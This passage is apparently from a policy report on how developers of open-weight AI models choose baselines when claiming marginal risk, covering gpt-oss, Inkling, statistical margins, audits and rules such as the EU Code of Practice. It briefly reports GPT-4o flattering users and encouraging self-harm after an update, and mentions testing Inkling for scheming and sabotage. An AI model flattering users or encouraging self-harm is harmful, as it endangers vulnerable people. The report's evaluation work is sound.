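However, the shortcut makes the models already online look safer than they are. In the example, testers would record a score of 58% for a model from which a determined attacker could already get 66%. If the danger threshold were 65%, no one would notice that an existing model had crossed it. That is a serious omission when estimating total risk or measuring how far open models have moved from a fixed baseline. A developer that can't afford to train every rival model could at least train the strongest one.

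Giving models the same further training might also reveal differences between models that look alike when published. Wallace and colleagues say benchmark scores leave out how easy a model is to train further, how easy it is to run, and how often it makes things up. In a test of factual recall without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of questions wrongly. An attacker who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones gains less from such a model. But these errors reduce its marginal risk only if rival models are more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues compare it on this test only with OpenAI's own o4-mini, which got 75% wrong.

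The comparison with o3 errs in the other direction. It uses a version of o3 that refuses nothing, so a lower score for the open model is reassuring only if attackers can get that much help from the real o3, which has safeguards. An outside reviewer suggested measuring the gap by scoring a closed model with its refusals counted as zero, then filling in the refused questions with the open model's answers. The improvement would show what open weights add for someone who already has a guarded service, which is the controlled-access comparison. OpenAI declined because closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its benchmarks. That is a fair reason not to run the test, but it also means that those benchmarks cannot measure how much help a hosted model's safeguards withhold from an attacker.

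### Which rivals count, and from what date

When OpenAI began its comparison, the main open rival was DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. Agarwal and colleagues say these two models had advanced so far that gpt-oss no longer moved the state of the art significantly. SecureBio had tested only R1-0528 among the open rivals, because the newer models came out too late for it to include. The outside evidence therefore shows gpt-oss a few points ahead of an older model, while the evidence that newer models had caught up comes from OpenAI's own follow-up tests.

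Adding the new models was correct under a moving baseline, because an attacker can download them as soon as they appear. But a developer can keep looking for rivals until it gets the answer it wants. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but the documents would look much the same if it had. A developer could remove the doubt by choosing a closing date for the reference set before testing starts, and reporting results for both the original set and the set at release. If the verdict changes between the two, readers learn that it depends on a model that may be only weeks old and that few people have tested.

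Comparing models one benchmark at a time can show that some existing model nearly matches the new one on each benchmark, but not that any single existing model matches it on all of them. Suppose an attack has two steps, and a model's score on each benchmark is the chance that it gets an attacker through one of them. One existing model might nearly match the new model on the first step and another on the second, while neither is as likely to get an attacker through both.

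| Model | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Rival B | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| New model | 60% | 60% | 36% |

On each step, an existing model matches the new one, so a reviewer who compared them step by step would find no advance. Yet an attacker who uses a single model would double the chance of success by switching to the new one. Only an attacker who already knows to use A for the first step and B for the second would gain nothing. The ability to combine existing models, usually a cause for concern, therefore reduces how much the new model adds. OpenAI found that "no single open model consistently outperforms the others" in biology, which closely resembles the situation in the table but leaves open how much a versatile new model would help someone who uses only one.

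Choosing the best rival on each benchmark also tends to overstate that rival's ability, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose three rivals would each score 60% on an endless supply of questions. On a 100-question test, each score will typically be off by about 5 points either way. If those errors are independent, the highest of the three scores will average about 64%, so a new model whose true level was 64% would seem to add nothing. The bias is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, since a harder set lowers every score, but it grows with the number of rivals. A reviewer can avoid it by choosing the strongest rival on one set of questions and comparing it with the new model on another.

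Benchmarks can mislead systematically if developers train their models to do well on them. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that this had happened with gpt-oss, and that it scored below even some smaller Qwen models on private or unusual tests. Greenblatt thought this plausible but replied that competing open models were probably also tuned to benchmarks to some extent. If all of them are, the scores exaggerate every model's ability, but the differences between them could still be roughly right. Unpublished questions, like those in TroubleshootingBench, partly address the problem.

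### Thinking Machines Lab's comparison for Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released its models Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published the next day, explains the decisions to release them. Because neither model was among the most capable available, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open models posed.

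The company used three kinds of test. Its own evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, cyber dangers, a wide range of other misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages that could include images or audio. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users. The company also ran its own study of how dangerous the models could become after further training.

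The internal results were "in line with other open-weight models", and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It also wrote that finding no advance in dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". It said it had considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use.

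That qualification is the best part of the assessment, and Inkling-Small shows why it is needed. The small model scores 40% on a composite index of general ability, and the large one scores 41%. In compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of processor memory, which takes four of Nvidia's B300 chips, whereas Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and fits on one. Many more people can therefore afford to run the small model. A comparison of abilities alone would miss this and conclude that the small model adds nothing to the large one, which people had been able to download for two weeks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same finding of no material uplift as the larger model's card, but does not explain how the company weighed the cheaper hardware.

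Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does not name the models used for comparison in its risk verdict. On general benchmarks, it compares Inkling with five open models: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scores 29.7% without tools and GLM-5.2 scores 40.1%. Results like this make the verdict plausible, since a stronger general model was already available, but they don't establish it, because general ability is an unreliable guide to a particular danger. The ranking also changes between tests. On a test of factual recall, Inkling scores 43.9% and GLM-5.2 scores 38.1%, although DeepSeek V4 Pro beats both.

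The card has no audio scores for any of the five rivals, so using them as the reference set would leave no baseline for one of the abilities the company singled out. The card for Inkling-Small, two weeks later, lists a largely different group of open models, including Inkling and MiMo V2.5, which has audio scores. If the company used the same list for its risk comparison, which it does not state, then Inkling, released in mid-July, became part of the baseline for Inkling-Small, released at the end of the month.

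Neither card gives scores for chemical or biological tests. Their safety scores come from tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing innocent ones. Inkling does well on these, but as Wallace and colleagues point out, such tests are run on the version the developer released, and a determined attacker may use a different one.

The post also recommends opening access in stages. One stage is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model while the provider keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. Thinking Machines Lab sells such a service, called Tinker, and thinks it offers most of the benefits of openness at a lower risk than publishing the weights. By that reasoning, an assessment of Inkling would also compare publishing its weights with offering it only through Tinker. The company mainly compared Inkling with other developers' open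 models.

### Reference sets in other releases

Meta is the other large American developer to have published weights in the second half of 2026. In August it released the open model Muse Glimmer and promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October. The table lists it with the two assessments above. "Not checked" means that the developer may or may not have named a reference set.

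| Model | Reference set for the risk comparison | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking; also o3 | Might add slightly to biological capability, no significant advance |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (July 2026) | Existing open-weight models, none named | No material addition to risk |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | None named in the launch post | Met the thresholds in Meta's framework |
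| Muse Glimmer, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1, Ergo | Not checked | Not checked |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report. The post itself mentions extra safety training and "strong safeguards" but does not compare the model's risks with those of other open models. The comparison in its title covers only American models. That limit may matter to customers, but an attacker can just as easily download a Chinese model.

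A baseline would be especially useful here because, earlier in the year, Meta could not rule out that its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the company's "high risk" threshold in chemistry and biology without mitigations (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026). Meta released that model after adding several layers of protection that reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". If Muse Spark Open is about as capable, it could meet the framework's requirements in several ways. Its protections might survive modification by users, its dangerous abilities might be weaker, or Meta might have judged that it adds little to what existing tools provide. The third explanation depends entirely on the reference set. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply to open and closed models, but the same standard can be much harder to meet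 once the weights are public.

According to Meta, Muse Spark Open also runs on two desktop computers, so a competing model that needs as much hardware as Kimi K3 would be a poor substitute.

### Why "within noise" does not mean equal

Testers often describe a small difference as "within noise", meaning that chance could have produced it. As with the null result in the laboratory trial, this does not show that there is no difference. Suppose that a new model answers 64 of 100 questions correctly and an existing one answers 60 of another 100. The difference is 4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one set of questions to another, is

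√(0.64 × 0.36/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.069,

or 6.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from about −9 to +17 points. The result fits a new model that is somewhat worse than the old one. It fits one that is 17 points better just as well as it fits one that is 9 points worse. "Within noise" is a true description of this result, and so is "possibly a large advance".

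Testers can narrow the interval without extra testing by giving both models the same 100 questions. Suppose both models get 55 right, only the new one gets another 9, only the old one gets another 5, and both fail on the remaining 31. The scores are still 64 and 60, but because the models differ on just 14 questions, the interval for the new model's lead shrinks to about −3 to +11 points. This interval still includes a lead of 10 points.

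The benchmarks in the gpt-oss study were about this size. SecureBio's virology test had 101 questions, and TroubleshootingBench drew on 52 laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intervals are several points wide, which makes it hard to say whether two models are comparable. Asking each question many times helps a little by averaging out the randomness in a model's answers, but the bigger problem remains that 52 procedures are a small sample of everything a biologist might get wrong.

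Results from long simulated cyberattacks are even noisier, because testers can run so few of them. Forkast reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, yet completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is also a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. If the true success rate were 10%, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

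A rule that approves any model whose lead over existing models is "not significant" rewards poor testing, because a developer can improve its chance of approval by asking fewer questions. Suppose the new model's true score is 70% and the existing model's is 60%. A test with 100 separate questions for each model will miss the difference about 68% of the time, and a test with 25 each will miss it about 89% of the time.

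### Setting the margin before the test

An acceptance margin shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The reviewer decides how large a lead would be tolerable and approves the model only if the whole interval lies below that figure. Medical researchers use the same method to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. With a margin of 10 points, the result of 64 against 60 fails because the interval reaches +17. It still fails narrowly if both models answer the same questions, because the interval then reaches +11. If the developer had asked each model a separate set of 1,000 questions and got the same percentages, the interval would run from about 0 to +8, and the model would pass. Under this rule, a developer that tests too little weakens its own case, which is appropriate because the decision to release a model's weights cannot be reversed.

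The rule also separates statistical significance from size. A model with a lead of 2 points and an interval from 1 to 3 is significantly better than its rival, but it passes a test with a 5-point margin because the whole interval is below 5. Whether the significant lead that gpt-oss had on TroubleshootingBench is tolerable depends on how large that lead could be. Wallace and colleagues do not give a figure for how large an advance would count as significant for the frontier, so their verdict rests on judgement at this point.

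Before seeing any scores, reviewers have to write down the margin and the other choices that can change the answer: the reference set and its closing date, the training and tools each model gets, and the number of questions. They also need to decide how to combine several benchmarks. If passing every benchmark is required, a harmless model will sometimes fail by chance. Requiring a pass on only "most" is too lenient if the failed benchmark tests the skill that attackers lack.

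A strict margin requires many test questions. If both models' true scores are equal, at around 60%, a test needs about 1,500 separate questions per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model's lead is below 5 points. If the new model is 4 points better, ruling out a 5-point lead takes many thousands more. Few benchmarks written by specialists are nearly that long. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, and testers can pool several benchmarks if they assume the benchmarks measure much the same thing. Otherwise, the developer has to openly accept a wider margin or admit that its evidence cannot support a claim of equivalence.

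Choosing the margin is harder than applying it, because benchmark scores don't directly measure risk. Five more correct answers in a hundred might make no difference to an attack, or might supply the one thing an attacker was missing. Human trials could eventually connect scores to risk. Until then, human experts' scores give a rough idea of how large a margin is. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%, and Wallace and colleagues put the 80th percentile at 54%. A 10-point margin would be nearly as wide as that 12-point gap, which few biologists would dismiss as noise.

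## Whether a baseline choice can be audited

A developer that calls its model's marginal risk small is asking people to trust its estimate of how far the model raises risk above a baseline. An auditor can ask whether the developer stated that baseline, applied it correctly, and chose the right one. The auditor can settle the first two questions with records and repeat tests, but the third depends partly on judgement, however good the records are.

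In the running example, which is invented, a developer reports that attackers succeed 5.0% of the time with the best existing open model and 5.5% with its own, and its acceptance margin is 1 percentage point. An auditor can see which baseline the developer used and repeat the test. That might reveal that the developer tested the existing model without web access, or overlooked a stronger one released a month earlier. A competent auditor should find such mistakes. But if there are none, a critic can still object that the developer should have subtracted 2.0%, the success rate with ordinary resources, which would make the increase 3.5 points instead of 0.5 and put it over the margin.

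An audit can at least narrow that dispute by checking whether attackers can afford the hardware to run the reference model, whether the developer could have offered a hosted service instead, and which baseline the developer used last time. A company that switches from a fixed baseline to a moving one just as its models stop passing should explain why.

The auditor can also publish the verdict under each baseline. If the release passes under all of them, nobody needs to argue about which to use. If it passes only under the moving baseline, the decision depends on whether developers should be held responsible for dangerous capabilities that others have already made available, and an auditor has no special authority on that question.

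### What an auditor needs on record

Auditors can check a decision only against records made at the time. For a baseline, a record with seven entries would cover most of what can change the risk assessment's conclusion.

The reference set needs a date and exact version names, since developers often reuse a name for a much better model. It also needs an inclusion rule, such as "every downloadable model within five points of the best score on a named biology test on 1 July". Without a rule, an auditor can see which models the developer tested but cannot tell whether one is missing. The record should also describe the attacker and state the training, tools and number of attempts that testers gave each model, including rivals' models.

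The acceptance margin also needs a date, to show that the developer set it before seeing any scores. The developer can easily prove the date without revealing anything sensitive by putting the margin, the reference set and the test questions in a file and publishing the file's cryptographic hash. The hash is a short string that would change if anyone edited the file, so an auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The developer could still have run the tests privately before publishing the hash, so the auditor would also want the logs of earlier runs.

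A retest trigger is an event that reopens the assessment, such as a new method of drawing out a model's abilities or evidence that few attackers can run the reference model. Retesting cannot undo the release of the weights, but it can give defenders warning and correct the baseline for the next release.

The last entry is the running change since a fixed date, which shows how far small increases have added up. This is hard to maintain because once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, further progress no longer affects the score. Before retiring an old test, the developer has to run it and its replacement on the same models so that earlier and later scores can be compared.

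The table shows how much of this record an outsider can fill in from OpenAI's main published documents on gpt-oss and Thinking Machines Lab's on Inkling. "Not found" is weaker than "No" because a less prominent document may contain the answer.

| Entry | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set and date | Partly: models named, no closing date | No: existing open models, none named |
| Inclusion rule | Partly: OpenAI added rivals as they came out | Not found |
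| Actor | Yes: a well-funded attacker who trains the model further | Not found |
| Elicitation for each model | Yes, including the unequal treatment of rivals | Partly: further training of Inkling, nothing on rivals |
| Margin set before testing | No figure | No figure found |
| Retest trigger | Not found | Not found |
| Running change from a fixed date | Partly: a verdict against a threshold tied to 2021, no running total | No biological scores to compare |

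OpenAI's record has attracted more criticism because it is much fuller. Wallace and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI trained its own model further but left rival models unchanged. Outsiders can't tell whether the Inkling assessment made the same unequal comparison. Thinking Machines Lab may well have reached the right verdict, but outsiders would have to repeat most of the work to check.

### Checks before and after release

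Open weights let outsiders repeat the work. Anyone with enough computing power can test a public model without the developer's permission, retrain it as an attacker might, and publish the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this openness to research among the main advantages of such models. If the reference models are open too, the comparison stays repeatable for years. An outsider could even give the rival models the same further training as gpt-oss, which OpenAI lacked the capacity to do. The comparison with o3 could become impossible to repeat, because OpenAI controls access to that model and can retire it.

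All this comes too late to stop the release. An audit that can prevent a release needs access to the model while the developer still controls the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of OpenAI's models. After an update to the hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

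The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) indicates what such access involves. Under its safety chapter, which independent experts drafted, developers should give evaluation teams the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past results, and enough computing power to repeat runs. It lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Those four weeks are twice as long as Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

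The baseline can also change within four weeks. Two of the three open rivals in the gpt-oss comparison came out while OpenAI was already testing. An auditor could freeze the reference set on the first day, report the full results against it, and then run a shorter check against any new models just before release. A staged release makes the timing easier because outsiders can test the hosted version while the developer can still change its plans.

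Developers can also discourage unwelcome findings. The Code of Practice gives some protection to evaluators who test models already on the market. Developers may not retaliate legally against evaluators who meet certain conditions, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. That delay is tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can still repair. For an audit before an open release, a six-week delay could mean that the public learns of a problem after the weights are out, unless the auditor can also report it directly to a regulator.

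### Tests that nobody can publish

Some of the evidence has to stay confidential. Publishing a set of biology questions can ruin it as a test, because developers may train later models on the answers, deliberately or not. The questions may also reveal which obstacles experts think matter most to an attacker. But if only the developer can see the questions, outsiders are in the same position as readers of the horsepox paper, who were told the committee's conclusion but couldn't see its deliberations.

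A workable compromise is to publish the number of questions, the skills they test, the scoring method, and the results with their uncertainty. Vetted auditors would see the questions and the models' answers, while any classified material would stay with government evaluators. The EU has a roughly similar arrangement, in which developers send a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, which must respect commercial confidentiality. Under the Code of Practice, one way for developers to show that others could reproduce a result is to give the Office their test data and code securely.

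The report must include at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more, and often should. If one question in ten is defective, five random samples have a 59% chance of including no defective questions. With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 4%.

Finding people to review the samples may be difficult. They need to know biology and AI testing, handle secrets safely, and have no stake in the result. Anthropic's policy for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports excludes any organisation with a financial interest in the company, and anyone involved in the review who has a close personal relationship with an employee. It also warns against reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work from Anthropic and similar companies. This condition could exclude much of a small field. An organisation that wrote a test and ran it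 for the developer also shouldn't be the only judge of the test's quality.

Anthropic's policy handles secrets sensibly. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and the company asks them to say publicly whether anything it removed bears on their disagreements with it. Readers can then learn whether the removed material matters to those disagreements without seeing it.

### Which rules name a baseline

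Most current rules on disclosure and audit leave the choice of baseline to the developer or specify it only for a narrow purpose.

| Rule or commitment | Baseline |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, general requirement | None: risks must be "acceptable" |
| EU Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" models | A model that has passed an assessment, or that predates the Code |
| EU Code of Practice, security exemption | Any more capable model that people can download |
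| California's SB 53 | Public information from sources other than AI models like the one under review |
| New York's RAISE Act | None in the state's summary at signing |
| US companies' commitment to hire auditors | None reported |
| Anthropic's policy | The best AI models of 2023, as an example, for one biological threshold |
| US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | The published model trained with the most computing |

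According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to explain why they think so. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail, which comes close to a retest trigger. But the Code doesn't specify a baseline for judging the risks. Its definition of biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Whether a model lowers a barrier depends on what attackers already have, and a company could choose as its baseline what they had in 2021 or what they had last week.

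The Code's security exemption is clearer. A company need not follow the Code's rules against theft for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that people can download. The open model doesn't have to be safe, which makes sense for a rule about theft. A model that equals the best open model still needs protection. The wording leaves unclear whether the exemption applies to a model that is worse than the open one at most things but better at virology. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for companies that want to follow the Code, repeats the condition without clarifying this. The exemption hardly affects open releases, because the duty to protect the weights ends when the company publishes them.

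The provision for "similarly safe or safer" models matters more. It lets a company skip some checks if it can show that a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The Code of Practice sets three conditions for the comparison. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

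The reference model must also either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report sent to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model and have no other reason to think it dangerous. It therefore can't rely on a recent open model whose developer never reported to the AI Office, however many people have downloaded it. The provision requires new models to match a safe system, unlike a moving baseline, which lets them match a dangerous one. It doesn't stop a company from citing dangerous competitors in its general explanation of why a risk is acceptable.

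One weakness is that an older model can qualify as a baseline because of its date, without anyone having assessed it. Another is that a company that successfully claims similarity no longer has to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, before or after release. It may not have to publish a summary of its report either, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The company must still justify the claim to the AI Office, so a regulator can audit it, but the public sees the least about these cases, which rely most on a comparison.

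Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recall order for open weights can at most stop the developer and hosting platforms from distributing more copies.

### American laws and company commitments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets an unusually explicit baseline by excluding the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use the exclusion if a textbook gives the same answer as its model, but not if only an existing open model does. The exclusion covers only information, though, and biosecurity experts worry largely about a model's ability to find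 out why a user's experiment failed, which no textbook does in the same form.

SB 53 also requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't make them use any. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can break a promise to compare its model with named rivals, but it probably can't break a promise to consider the wider ecosystem "as appropriate".

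New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state's summary at the time described duties to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it did not specify a baseline. Hochul and legislators had agreed to bring the Act closer to California's law, so the final text may contain a similar exclusion for public information.

The American government is also relying on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. Thinking Machines Lab and Amazon, which published open-weight models in 2026, are not among the six. If the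 auditors check only that a company followed its own procedures, they could approve a release without considering whether the company's baseline made sense.

Anthropic's policy separates checks on procedure from checks on reasoning. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company kept its main procedural promises, without judging the results. If Anthropic relied on competitors' models to justify a decision, this reviewer could confirm that the company published the required comparison. In a separate review of the reasoning in a Risk Report, outside reviewers could dispute the comparison itself.

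Anthropic has to commission that second review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. A doubtful baseline for biological weapons would not trigger a review, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for one. The review also comes late, because the chief executive approves the report before the board and the reviewers receive it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic hopes eventually to have their comments before the board considers the report. A developer of open weights that copied this timetable would get the review after it had released the weights and could no longer withdraw them.

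### An export rule tied to the best open model

One government rule tied its threshold directly to open models. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced model with published weights, so the limit could "float upwards", in the words of *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

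If somebody had published an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been freed from the controls that day, even if the publisher was foreign and had done no safety testing. For models that companies built on top of open ones, the National Law Review reports that the rule applied if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. With an open model at 3 × 10²⁶, that limit would have been 7.5 × 10²⁵.

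This baseline was about as easy to audit as a baseline can be. Companies have computing records, and one that was unsure could ask the government to classify its model. The main difficulty was that developers of open models don't always publish how much computing they used. But a count of operations is a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many exploitation tasks as GLM-5.2, although Z.AI built both on the same base model. An auditor could therefore have confirmed that a company applied the baseline correctly without learning much about what an attacker would gain from the model.

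Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody found out how the rule would have worked. Because the department said it objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, the withdrawal is not evidence about the floating limit.

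*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a later directive, from June 2026, in which the department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Naming models avoids a badly chosen threshold, but outsiders have less to check unless the government explains why it chose those models and not others.

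### Reporting standards

Companies could agree on how to report a baseline without waiting for a law, but existing standards give them little help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that the main international standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and deal mostly with systems built for one task. Model cards are more relevant, but developers use them unevenly. When Casper and colleagues tried to compare developers' efforts to remove dangerous material from training data, they found that model cards often left out how much data the developer had removed.

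STREAM, a more specific standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a model report should contain about chemical and biological evaluations, including how testers drew out the model's abilities and how people performed on the same questions. Following it would fill in much of the elicitation entry. But in STREAM, "baseline" mainly means the human score, not what an attacker already had.

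Chen and colleagues come closer in their framework for comparing a new AI system with the process it will replace. They ask evaluators to report the difference against each baseline they declare, which could include an earlier system, people working alone, or no system at all. Evaluators would also record the assumptions behind every measurement and whether they held. For an open model, they would report the results for the fixed and moving baselines side by side. They would also have to state how many attackers they assume would switch to another model, which currently tends to go unmentioned.

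The acceptance margin would probably meet the most resistance. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores depend on the reviewers' judgement, the criteria are demanding for a young industry, and most of the large companies have since revised their frameworks. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%, so unsolved science does not fully explain the low scores.

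### Safety cases built on marginal risk

A safety case goes further than a report by making a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a pattern for arguing that a new system is at least as safe as an existing one. The developer must name the existing system, show that both were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, and show, at a stated level of confidence, that any increase in risk is no larger than a set margin. In a separate part of the argument, the developer explains why the existing system is a suitable comparison. The evidence includes an independent audit of the tests.

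This structure suits an audit because it separates the choice of baseline from the measurements. An auditor can accept every number and still reject the argument for the baseline. Many developers' documents on open models combine the two, so that a sentence such as "no material uplift over existing models" both sets the baseline and reports the result.

The worked example shows how easily a safety case can still go wrong. A government office wanted to replace one of two human reviewers of contract bids with an AI model. Across 200 invented bids, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% with two humans and 2.8% with one human and the AI, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues set the margin at 5%. If the margin limits the increase, a system with 8.0% inconsistency would pass, even though that is well over twice the human rate. If it limits the total, the comparison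 with humans is unnecessary. The paper treats the −0.2 as the marginal risk in one place and compares the 2.8% with the margin in another, so an auditor would have to ask which was meant. The same ambiguity in a safety case for an open model would make it unclear whether the margin applied to marginal or total risk.

Lee and colleagues also leave out the part of the argument that justifies the comparison, since the office had already accepted the human process. That is reasonable for contract bids, but for an open model this justification would be the most contested part of the case. In one of their shorter illustrations, they infer that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used ones. A developer could copy that reasoning almost word for word to justify matching a dangerous model.

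A better safety case for an open release might claim that publishing the weights raises a novice's chance of success by no more than 1 percentage point over a listed set of models. To support this, the developer would need evidence that novices would find and use the listed models, that testers made an equal effort with all of them, and that the new model adds nothing when attackers combine it with the others. The developer would also have to argue that a 1-point increase is tolerable. An auditor could test the first three claims but not the fourth, because trials can show how large the increase is but not whether it is acceptable.

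### What medical-device clearance shows about chains

Lee and colleagues have another pattern for updates, in which each version only has to be no worse than the one before. American medical-device regulation has relied on a similar idea for half a century. Under a procedure known as 510(k), a manufacturer can get most moderate-risk devices onto the market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way. Many chains of comparison lead back to devices that were on sale before Congress created the system in 1976, and whose makers had never had to prove them safe. (Models that predate the EU's Code have a similar advantage.)

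*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one of these chains. The FDA had cleared the implant, made by DePuy, without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices. An auditor who examined only the last comparison, which listed similarities between the new hip and its immediate predecessors, might have found nothing wrong. To see how far the design had drifted, the auditor would have had to follow the chain back or compare the new hip with a fixed standard of safety. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that clearance by equivalence generally could not show a device to be safe and effective, because nobody had established that the early predicates were. The committee recommended replacing the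 procedure, which the FDA still uses.

Some medical device manufacturers used to match a new device's purpose to one earlier device, called a predicate, and its technology to another, although no single predicate had both. The FDA's 2014 guidance ruled this out. A developer that compares its model with a different rival on each benchmark is doing something similar, so an auditor should ask for at least one comparison with a single rival across all the tests.

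Chains of comparison also cause trouble when an early reference turns out to be unsafe. Boston Scientific recalled a bladder sling called ProteGen in 1999, but by then the FDA had cleared a competitor's sling by comparison with it. That sling stayed on sale and became a predicate for others. The Code of Practice offers a partial remedy. If a company's reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped. That could work for a hosted model, but an open model's weights might already have been in circulation for much longer than six months.

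It is less clear whether the Code prevents chains of comparisons from forming. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, but the text doesn't plainly state whether a model meets this requirement if it skipped independent evaluation by claiming similarity to an earlier one. If the AI Office decides that it doesn't, such a model can't serve as a reference for the next. Otherwise, the tenth model in a row could qualify by comparison with the ninth, and an auditor would need the record of change since a fixed date to notice any drift.

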